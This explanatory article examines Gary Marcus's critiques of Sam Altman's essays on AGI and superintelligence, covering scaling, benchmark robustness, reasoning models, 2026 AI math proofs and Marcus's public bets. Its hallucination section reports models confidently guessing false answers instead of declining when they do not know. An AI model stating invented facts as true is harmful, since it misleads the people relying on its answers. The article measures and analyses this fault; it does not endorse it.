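# Gary Marcus's replies to Sam Altman's essays on AGI and superintelligence

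## Altman's three essays and Marcus's charge of hype

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of Geometric.AI, a machine-learning company that Uber bought. Between September 2024 and February 2025, Altman published three essays about how close AI had come to human ability and what would follow. Marcus, who had criticised the technology behind ChatGPT for years, answered that the essays' claims were hype. The two still disagreed in 2026.

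In May 2023 Altman and Marcus testified side by side at a US Senate hearing, where, according to a later AFP profile of Marcus, they urged politicians to take AI seriously and consider regulating it. By then they had already been quarrelling for a year over a technical question. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text; its makers usually train it further to follow instructions. Scaling means improving such models with more data, larger networks and more computing power. In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which disputed that scaling would lead to real understanding. Marcus (2025) repeated its two central points in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. The first was that the tests on which bigger models did better did not measure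 comprehension. The second was that the "scaling laws", the observed relationships between a model's measured performance and the resources spent on it, were only observations and might stop holding.

Altman replied at the time with one line, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, and Elon Musk also made fun of the essay. Marcus has since conceded that he wrote it "too soon", but he meant only that the world was not ready for it.

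People use the terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" loosely. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. OpenAI's definition, which Time quotes, is stricter and requires "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." Superintelligence, which goes beyond AGI, is AI far more capable than any human at most intellectual tasks, or, in the OpenAI phrase that VentureBeat cites, "vastly smarter than humans".

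### What Altman claimed

The first essay, "The Intelligence Age", appeared on 23 September 2024. Altman attributed AI's progress to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which he said had worked and had become "predictably better with scale". In a passage that the technology writer M.G. Siegler reproduces, Altman credited this to an algorithm that can learn the rules underlying any body of data, and that gets better at helping people with hard problems as it gets more data and computing power. He then made the forecast that drew headlines: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". He added that it might take longer but that he was confident of getting there.

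Altman's suggestion that superintelligence could be "a few thousand days" away covers a wide range of dates. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, calculated that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is just under fourteen. Counting from the essay's date, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in June 2038. VentureBeat remarked that 1,000 days, or 2.7 years, was much sooner than most experts expected, which is true, but Altman had written "a few thousand". His forecast was not much of a departure for OpenAI. As Glenn Lockwood notes in a collection of such predictions, the company had said in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years. That would be by May 2033, well inside Altman's range.

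Altman hedged elsewhere too, allowing that the story would "not be an entirely positive" one and mentioning disruption to jobs, though he expected most jobs to change slowly. He was much firmer about the technology, writing, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) contrasted that line with the fact that AI "still makes things up, behaves unpredictably and costs a ton".

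*Reflections* (Altman, 2025), the second essay, was posted on the evening of 5 January, American time. It mostly looks back on ChatGPT's first two years and on the weekend in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Altman. The claims about AGI take up a few paragraphs near the end. Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to turn its aim to superintelligence. He added that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with some independence, "may" start to "join the workforce" in 2025 and make a real difference to what companies produce. The claim about agents was hedged but had a date, so anyone could check it once 2025 was over. The claim to know how to build AGI had no date. Only building AGI would confirm it, and it is hard to say how many years without AGI would refute it. Altman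 did set himself one loose deadline, writing that he was "pretty confident that in the next few years, everyone will see what we see". Near the top of the same essay, he had written that there was "still so much we don't know, and it's still so early".

In *Three Observations*, published on 9 February, Altman (2025) tried to put the case in economic terms. He began by calling AGI "a weakly defined term" and defining it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". That is a good deal easier to achieve than OpenAI's older definition, which requires outperforming people at most paid work. Whether OpenAI has fulfilled the claim in "Reflections" depends on which definition Altman was using there, and the word "traditionally" suggests the older one.

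The three observations fit together as an argument about investment.

1. A model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Multiply the resources by ten and intelligence rises by some fixed step; to get the same step again, multiply by ten again. Each equal gain therefore costs ten times as much as the gain before it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. Altman's example is the price per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), which he says fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At tenfold a year, the drop over some fifteen months would have been nearer twentyfold, so the example runs well ahead of the rule.
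3. The social and economic value of each further step in intelligence is "super-exponential". Altman concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

If value rose only in step with intelligence, the logarithmic relationship would soon make further investment senseless, because each step takes ten times as much spending. Altman's conclusion about investment therefore depends on his claim that the benefits grow even faster than the spending. Yet this is the one observation for which he offers no measurement. The cost claim is much easier to test, because anyone with price lists and a fixed test can check it every year. The claim about intelligence is harder to test than the cost claim but easier than the value claim. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and a researcher who measures something else, such as how well a model predicts text, has to argue separately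 that this amounts to the same thing.

The rest of the essay mixes modest claims with very large ones. Altman asked readers to imagine a software agent that could eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need "lots of human supervision" and be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He gave no date for this agent. He also wrote that anyone in 2035 should be able to command intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025, but there is no obvious way to measure this.

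### How Marcus replied

Marcus seems not to have answered "The Intelligence Age" directly, but he had already published his general opinion of Altman. Six days before the essay appeared, Fortune ran an extract from his book *Taming Silicon Valley* under the headline *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (Marcus, 2024). Hoffmann's *'Not on the Best Path'* quotes the book's complaint that AI is on the wrong path "either technically or morally". In November 2024, Marcus challenged the central idea of "The Intelligence Age" in *An AI rumor you won't want to miss*, without addressing the essay itself. He suspected that, "contra Altman", pure scaling had reached the point of diminishing returns.

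Marcus responded to "Reflections" immediately. He mocked it on X and also posted a serious thread there the same night, which he republished on Substack on 6 January as *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*. The title is somewhat stronger than anything in Altman's essay, but the post is more careful. In it, Marcus lists faults of language models that he had been pointing out for years, some of them for decades, and says that none has a "principled" solution. On whether he was absolutely certain that AGI was not in clear sight, he wrote, "No; I am a scientist," and promised to look at new evidence.

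Two weeks later, some fans believed OpenAI had already built AGI because its staff had been posting teasers about new models. Fortune (2025) reported Altman's response on 20 January: "Twitter hype is out of control again." He said OpenAI would not deploy AGI the next month, "nor have we built it", and asked fans to cut their expectations "100x". Marcus replied the same day in a short post headed "Breaking news: AGI is not imminent". He wrote that Altman's claim to know how to build AGI had given him "Elizabeth Holmes vibes", and that Altman had now "walked it back". He added that he was sorry Musk had not taken his million-dollar bet.

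Strictly speaking, Altman had not walked back his claim, because a company can be confident that it knows how to build something without having built it. He denied the rumour that AGI was weeks away, but he had never written that. Marcus's complaint is stronger if it is about the general impression Altman gave. Fortune reported that Altman was among the people promoting the new models, so he was calming excitement that he had helped to create.

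Marcus published the harshest of his early replies four days after "Three Observations", although it does not mention that essay. OpenAI had announced that it would release its big new model, known internally as Orion, as GPT-4.5 and not as the long-awaited GPT-5. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Marcus (2025) quoted "Reflections" and concluded that all this time "Altman was bluffing". His entire argument was "If Altman knew how to build AGI, he would build it." He did not come close to answering "Three Observations" until December 2025, when he disputed, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, what Altman had claimed about scaling "in a blog earlier this year", very probably that essay. Marcus wrote that Altman "bet the entire company on this notion" and "was wrong".

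By March 2026 Altman was saying in a talk that he would bet there was another new architecture to find, one as big an improvement as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, called this a "significant retrenchment" from "Reflections". His reading stretches both texts. Altman said that a better design probably exists, not that AGI needs one. Marcus also quoted the old claim as "We now know how to build AGI as it's usually understood", dropping the word "confident", which turned a statement of belief into a statement of fact. Still, someone who already knows how to build AGI would not usually advise others to look for a "mega breakthrough", so Marcus has reason to point out the change of tone.

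### What the charge of hype amounts to

Accusing someone of hype can mean that he is lying, honestly predicting more than the evidence supports, speaking too vaguely to be proved wrong, or making a claim, true or false, because it brings in money. Each of these accusations needs different evidence. Marcus has made most of them against Altman at various times and has not always distinguished between them.

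The accusation Marcus can best support is overconfidence. His post of 6 January amounts to this charge, and he made it plainly in a New York Times article of September 2025, quoted in Mind Matters (2025), which said Altman and others had "put far too much faith into a speculative and unproven hypothesis called scaling". This accuses them of being mistaken, not of lying. Marcus therefore needs to show only that the evidence available at the time did not justify their confidence, and his list of unsolved faults is at least the right kind of evidence. Altman's hedges answer the charge less well than one might expect, because they concern timing, jobs and social consequences. He hardly hedges about whether the technology will succeed, writing that the remaining problems "will" be solved and that "the road in front of us looks fairly clear".

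Bluffing is a much more serious charge, because a bluffer knows he can't back up his claim. Marcus's evidence is that GPT-5 had not appeared and that, according to a Wall Street Journal report of December 2024, the Orion project was behind schedule, expensive and disappointing. He contrasts this with Altman's public assurance a month earlier that "there is no wall". The evidence is suggestive, and the assurance looks bad if Altman had already seen the poor results when he wrote it. But the argument has a gap when applied to "Reflections", which opens by saying that OpenAI had moved on to a "next paradigm" of models that do complex reasoning, such as o1, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Altman could have known that Orion was disappointing and still sincerely believed that the newer method would succeed. He could also have known how to build something that OpenAI had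 not yet finished.

The comparison with Elizabeth Holmes has the same problem, but more acutely. Holmes founded Theranos, a blood-testing company, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding its investors. The case centered on what she had told them about existing machines that did not work as she described. Altman's disputed sentence expresses his company's confidence about a machine that does not exist yet. Anyone with a browser can examine his existing product, which has more than 300 million weekly users according to "Reflections". To support the comparison, Marcus would need something like internal messages or testimony showing that Altman doubted the claim when he made it, or told the public one thing and his engineers another. Marcus has produced nothing of that kind, though his word "vibes" honestly describes what he had.

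Marcus made the comparison to Holmes again in June 2025, after Altman published another essay, "The Gentle Singularity", which announced that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. Marcus complained on X that Altman "keeps doubling down on bigger and bigger promises", as Futurism's *Gary's Jawed* reported. Altman hit back and, according to Marcus in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, called him a "troll". Altman had already given a better answer in the essay, where he pointed out that hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT every day. That is a good reply to the suggestion that OpenAI is another Theranos, but it is little help in judging whether superintelligence is close, because a product can be enormously popular and still be far from superintelligent.

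Marcus is one of many who link talk of AGI to money. In March 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded the AI companies' talk of imminent human-level intelligence as marketing, and added that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. Marcus told AFP that Altman was no longer getting money "from the Silicon Valley establishment", and by then OpenAI had turned to Japan's SoftBank and to funds in the Middle East. The third observation in "Three Observations" ends by saying that investment should keep growing exponentially. Altman therefore has a financial motive, but it is less clear what that proves, since a chief executive who sincerely believed every word would have the same reason to publish. Siegler briefly wondered whether Altman had timed the third essay to get ahead of OpenAI's first television commercial, during the Super Bowl,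 but then noticed that the advertisement was almost the opposite of the essay. Marcus has incentives too, though neither man's incentives settle who is right. He writes a newsletter that depends on its subscribers, and he has long championed neurosymbolic AI, a rival approach that combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

Vagueness may be the fairest complaint about the first essay, though it is the one Marcus presses least. Siegler saw at once that Altman was confident of superintelligence "however you wish to define that". Altman wrote that it was possible within a few thousand days but might take longer, so no outcome could prove him wrong. The term AGI is just as vague. According to a CNBC report that Lockwood lists, Altman came to call it "not a super useful term", which is a reasonable view of a weakly defined word but an awkward one for somebody who had announced that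 he knew how to build AGI.

Altman's later forecasts are more specific. In "The Gentle Singularity" he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can work out novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. In March, Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that the cognitive capacity inside data centres would exceed the human capacity outside them, possibly by late 2028. There is no agreed way to measure total capacity of this kind. But late 2028 is only about 1,500 days after "The Intelligence Age", sooner than most readings of "a few thousand" days would suggest.

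## Marcus's argument that the faults of language models remain unsolved

The post that Marcus published on 6 January 2025 reads like a list of complaints, but it contains an argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Language models have certain faults that researchers have known about for years, and in some cases for decades.
2. Nobody has found a "principled" solution to any of them.
3. AGI requires solving them.
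4. Therefore AGI is not in clear sight.

Marcus never states the third step outright, writing only that the faults show how far AI is from "robust intelligence". His conclusion is also fairly mild, since he said he was not certain and told Hoffmann that a better idea "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more".

Marcus's argument depends heavily on the word "principled", which he doesn't define. He seems to mean a remedy that removes the cause of a fault rather than one that makes the fault rarer. If so, he could truthfully say that nobody had solved the problem even if models made fewer mistakes every year. So it matters whether he has identified the causes correctly.

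### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a model's training data and the cases it is later given. Marcus considers difficulty with such shifts the most important weakness of language models, and he has been demonstrating the problem since 1998. He told Hoffmann that he trained small neural networks that year to copy binary numbers, but gave them only even ones. The networks could copy some even numbers that were not in their training data, but they failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the training data had no examples with a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at interpolating between familiar cases and bad at extrapolating beyond them.

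His main evidence that modern models have the same fault came from researchers at Apple. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from a popular set of grade-school word problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They generated 50 batches of the 100 questions, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models on them. Each question required the same steps in every batch, so a system that had learned the method should have scored about the same on all 50. Gemma2-9B, one of Google's small models, scored over 12% better on its best batch than on its worst. On the original questions, 21 of the 25 models scored towards the top of their range for the new batches or above it, possibly because the originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers.

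The worst results came from adding an irrelevant remark, which cut scores by up to 65%. In one question Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The 65% figure is for Phi-3-mini, a small model. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe the drop for GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, as "negligible" on the plain variants, which used new names and numbers. The kiwi questions are better evidence for Marcus, because o1-preview, one of the strongest models in the study, also did significantly worse on them.

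Marcus's other example was a study of problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates. Aryan Gulati and colleagues used programs to rewrite some of the problems, and according to Marcus, o1 showed a "30% decrement" after minor variations, such as new variable names. A larger study, *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025), suggests that the new names were not the main cause of the drop. Hao, Zhai and Wan collected all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024 and made five variants of each. Four variants only renamed the symbols, sometimes with misleading names or gibberish. The fifth kept the plan of the proof but changed the setting and the answer.

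Across 18 models, renaming variables typically lowered scores by a couple of percentage points, while changing the setting lowered them by about ten. OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.5% on the original problems to 38.6% in the changed setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.4% to 63.5%, and Grok 4 from 60.1% to 45.5%. The gap persisted in stronger models. These results support Marcus's general claim better than his own example does, because applying a plan in a new setting is much closer to what people mean by understanding than coping with an odd variable name is.

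However, some of the loss may reflect harder calculations. In the example Hao and colleagues give, the answer to the original problem is a simple ratio, while the answer to the rewritten one is the root of a cubic equation. They also cite a 2026 study by Pavel Golikov and colleagues, who made 13 kinds of textual change to school-competition problems and found frontier models largely resilient. The best models now seem mostly able to handle superficial changes. It is less clear whether they can handle deeper ones, and the mathematical results of late 2026 bear on that question.

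### Hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no source. Marcus's explanation, which dates back to his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, is that neural networks lack "distinct, accessible, reliable database-style records". A database stores a chemist's birthplace in its own field, so a program can look it up or find that it is missing. A neural network has no such field to check because it spreads what it has learned across a shared set of numerical connections, so it may produce a plausible city when the fact is missing. As an example, Marcus wrote in Fortune in February 2025 that Grok 3, the new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had told him with certainty about a 5.6-magnitude earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened.

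The testing firm Artificial Analysis tests models' factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience, which allows a model to decline to answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed instead of declining on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

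These percentages are shares of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all the questions. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 right. A guessing rate of 59% on the other 30 means about 18 false answers and 12 refusals. A model that gets only 40 right but guesses at a rate of 4% is much more trustworthy, because it gives two or three false answers and declines nearly 60 times.

Marcus's explanation does not easily account for the spread between 4% and 59%. Google and OpenAI both build large language models, and as far as anyone outside the companies knows, neither has added the separate records he asked for. Yet when they lack an answer, one model mostly declines to respond while the other mostly guesses. So a network without such records doesn't have to make things up, and developers can greatly reduce guessing without changing the basic design. But Marcus is right that the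 fault persists. Gemini 4 Carbon is newer and stronger overall than Argon but guesses more often, so the problem isn't simply fading with each release. The test also covers only recall, and a model that declines to answer when it doesn't know about a chemist may still misreport a document it has been given.

### Common sense

Marcus thinks models lack common sense because they lack a world model, an internal representation of the things in a situation and how they change. He gave Hoffmann the example of river-crossing puzzles, for which a model produces an answer that resembles the right solution but contains absurd steps. He attributes this to the model having no real representation of a man, a woman or a boat. In 2014 he proposed a "comprehension challenge" in which an AI would watch a new film and explain why the characters acted as they did, or why a line was funny.

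Marcus's examples of errors become weaker evidence as newer models stop making those errors. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that later versions of GPT had fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus granted that the models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think that anyone had remedied the "lack of cognitive models of the world". He offered to bet that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis could find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to win.

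Alexander asked why progress should stop short of human level if each model solves more of these problems than the one before. He tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who got 73% right compared with GPT-3's 63%, yet nobody supposes that five-year-olds lack the part of the brain that models the world. In February 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd reported the same pattern with a newer model, o1, which could handle tasks that Marcus had said such systems failed.

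This record weakens Marcus's method more than his thesis. A failure that the next model corrects was poor evidence of a permanent limit. But if a critic can always find new failures, that is some evidence that the underlying faults remain, and Alexander acknowledged this by declining the bet. Settling the question would require testing each new model on fresh questions of constant difficulty and measuring how quickly the failures decrease. Lists of failures or repairs can't show that.

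### Whether more scaling would help

Altman's answer is that models get better with scale. Under the logarithmic rule in his third essay, if a model costs $100 million, one step up in intelligence costs $1 billion, two steps cost $10 billion and three cost $100 billion, or 1,000 times the starting figure. The rule therefore already implies diminishing returns, and Marcus does not refute it by pointing them out. The two men disagree about whether the curve continues and whether it measures intelligence.

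In his Fortune article of 19 February 2025, Marcus argued that pure scaling had failed. He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had called scaling laws empirical observations, not physical laws. His main example was Grok 3, which according to Musk used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2 and still made elementary mistakes. But the base-10 logarithm of 15 is about 1.2, so the improvement expected under Altman's formula was only a little more than one step, and nobody had said how many steps reliability would take. To show that progress had fallen below the predicted curve, Marcus would need a model that gained clearly less than the formula predicts. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) describes a later lecture in which he offered Meta's Llama 4 as an example,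 saying that it "fell off the curve". One company's disappointing model might be evidence of a general limit or only of problems with that model.

Marcus has a stronger argument about measurement. The scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020 are power laws: each time the resources grow tenfold, the model's error in predicting text shrinks by the same proportion. This can be written as error = a × R^(−b), where R is the resources and a and b are constants. Taking logarithms gives −log(error) = b × log R − log a, which has the form of Altman's formula if "intelligence" means the negative logarithm of prediction error. Marcus has denied since 2022 that predicting words amounts to comprehension, and the formula doesn't rebut him because it assumes that it does.

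The falling price of AI helps Altman somewhat. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, so Altman's tenfold figure was, if anything, cautious. In Epoch's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at a rate of 13-fold a year, so the cost on a single test can fall much faster than the trend. If every cost fell tenfold a year, a fixed budget would buy one of Altman's steps each year. But these prices are for using abilities that already exist, and the cost of reaching the next level for the first time may not fall at the same rate.

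*Sam Altman Concedes Scaling Alone Won't Reach AGI* (2026), an item in the newsletter AI the News That's Fit to Prompt, reported in March that Altman had reversed his position on scaling, but it quoted none of his words. The remark that Marcus seized on that month, about a better architecture still to be found, did not go that far. Marcus had announced a similar conversion in November 2023, when he greeted a talk Altman had just given in Cambridge as his "sweetest vindication" in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*. If Marcus read that talk correctly, Altman had doubts about pure scaling more than a year before "Reflections" and had little left to concede in 2026.

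### Reasoning models and the proofs of 2026

OpenAI had presented reasoning models such as o1 and o3 as the way forward. Marcus suspected that their best results came from fields where a company can generate its own training data. In mathematics or programming, a model can write thousands of attempted solutions, software can check which are right, and the company can train the next model on the correct ones, but nobody can check a business strategy that way. In his January post, Marcus complained that OpenAI had offered no clean test of o3 outside familiar areas and said that o1 might be barely better than GPT-4 at some language tasks. In Fortune, he noted that everyone was demonstrating these systems on the same kinds of maths and coding benchmarks.

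In the autumn of 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, and that each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. The Lean community has verified the proof.

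In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its procedure. He wrote that the system might be a legitimate step toward AGI or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He argued that Claude could not have done it without months of guidance from a brilliant mathematician, and that the pair had relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics with no counterpart in medicine or business. He compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that "didn’t generalize to all that much else".

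Marcus is right about the guidance, but he makes Claude's part sound smaller than Alpöge does. Alpöge says in the announcement that he steered the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the finish (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He credits Claude with a suggestion that he expects to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Marcus also called the proof "hardly elegant" at 250,000 pages. Within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *AI #196*). The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker still, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also drafts letters and writes software.

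The proofs do not refute the charge of unreliable reasoning, because reliability is about how often a system is right, and OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it tried. That rate is tolerable when answers can be checked, since people can discard the failures, but someone who wants advice about a tax return has no such check. Marcus made his exception for checkable fields well before these results, so he did not invent it to explain them away.

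Marcus's argument is weaker on distribution shift, because these models solved famous open problems, which had no solutions in the training data. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick of his own in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative". Earlier models had been bad at moving a method into a distant setting, as the Putnam variants showed. Only 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean check, and by Leech and colleagues' count the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Since Marcus used failures in mathematics as evidence of a general defect in January 2025, he can hardly dismiss successes there as a special case.

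Marcus's remaining claim is that the successes won't spread. He quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who observed that proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also knew of no direct practical use for the October results, though he expected some in time. But mathematics isn't the only field where answers can be checked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI and whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that the methods should work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, Marcus's exception for checkable work includes the research that could fix the other faults.

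### Whether AGI needs the faults solved

Marcus made his most direct argument that AGI requires reliability in June 2025, after Apple researchers published a second paper. They had tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus reported that Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version. The shortest solutions take 127 and 255 moves, so a model that solved seven discs 80% of the time and made only random errors should solve eight about 64% of the time. Random errors therefore don't explain Claude's results. It may have failed to follow the method or avoided writing out such a long answer. Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author of both Apple papers, told Marcus that giving the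 models the solution method had not helped.

An anonymous critic on X objected that many people also fail with eight discs. Marcus accepted this and replied that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer: "We don’t want an 'AGI' that fails to 'carry the one'". That is a sensible goal, but a higher standard than matching people across most cognitive work, and much higher than Altman's "at human level, in many fields". A system could meet Altman's definition and still have most of the faults Marcus describes, if it made no more mistakes than the people it replaced. Marcus has a better case under OpenAI's older, stricter definition, because it concerns paid work, and employers want work they don't have to redo.

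In November 2026, Marcus (2026) still called language models unreliable and poor at following instructions in *The great Generative AI unraveling*. He also cited studies that had found little return on companies' spending. He acknowledged that "There is an argument that things are improving", but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

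## Marcus's bets and what they test

Marcus has also offered to bet on his views, and a bet can be easier to check than a list of faults. Outsiders learn the most from a bet that has a date, stated conditions for winning, an independent judge, and odds that show how confident each side is. Someone who takes an even bet should think he has at least a 50% chance of winning, while someone who risks ten dollars to win one should be at least about 91% sure. An offer that the other side ignores is much less informative, because it shows only that one person was willing to bet. The other person's silence might mean that he has doubts, isn't interested or was too busy to reply.

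Altman is not a party to any of Marcus's known bets, and Marcus seems never to have offered him one. Marcus made his offers about AGI to Elon Musk, and he has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) covers another bet, on the progress of Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis, which has little to do with AGI.

The bets therefore test Altman's claims only indirectly. The one with Brundage ends on 31 December 2027, about 1,200 days after "The Intelligence Age", and most readings of "a few thousand days" extend years beyond that date. Marcus could therefore win without refuting Altman's case, though a win for Brundage would greatly strengthen it.

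### The offers to Elon Musk

In 2022 Musk told Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against it. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched his stake and other experts raised the total to $500,000, according to Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Marcus and Ernest Davis chose five tasks, of which AI had to manage three:

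- watch films and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives
- answer the same sort of questions about novels
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check

The futurist Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on his website, but Musk did not reply.

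Musk may have missed a good bet. Scott Alexander noted in a 2022 post, reproduced in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Gary Marcus*, that users of the forecasting site Metaculus thought Musk's side would probably win. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030.

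Marcus offered a much safer bet in April 2024. Musk had just guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". As Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, he offered to bet Musk $1 million that this would not happen by the end of 2025, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Marcus explained a few days later that he and Hankejh could win by finding just one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. He admitted that in Musk's place he wouldn't take the bet either.

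Musk did not answer, and Marcus would have won. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of old forecasts, judged Musk's to be "mostly false", though it added that AI's uneven abilities made the forecast difficult to evaluate. But many people who disagree with Marcus about language models would have gladly taken his side of the bet, so a win would have been weak evidence for his own theory.

On 31 August 2026 Musk forecast that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) complained that this was the old prediction with a new date. He had offered to bet Musk another million dollars and again got no reply.

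### The bet with Miles Brundage

Brundage worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness, and left in October 2024. On 30 December, a week before Altman posted "Reflections", Marcus and Brundage published the terms of their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can perform fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. The last column of the table gives an unofficial judgment based on the public evidence.

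| Task | Marcus first proposed it in | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch a new film, follow the twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | 2022 | Unclear |
| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | 2022 | Probably close |
| 3. Write brief biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious hallucinations | 2024 | Close |
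| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | 2024 | Close |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | 2024 | Close |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or for a non-expert | 2022 | Not met, but closer |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | 2024 | Not met |
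| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition | 2024 | Not met |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition | 2024 | Disputable |
| 10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | 2022 | Probably met |

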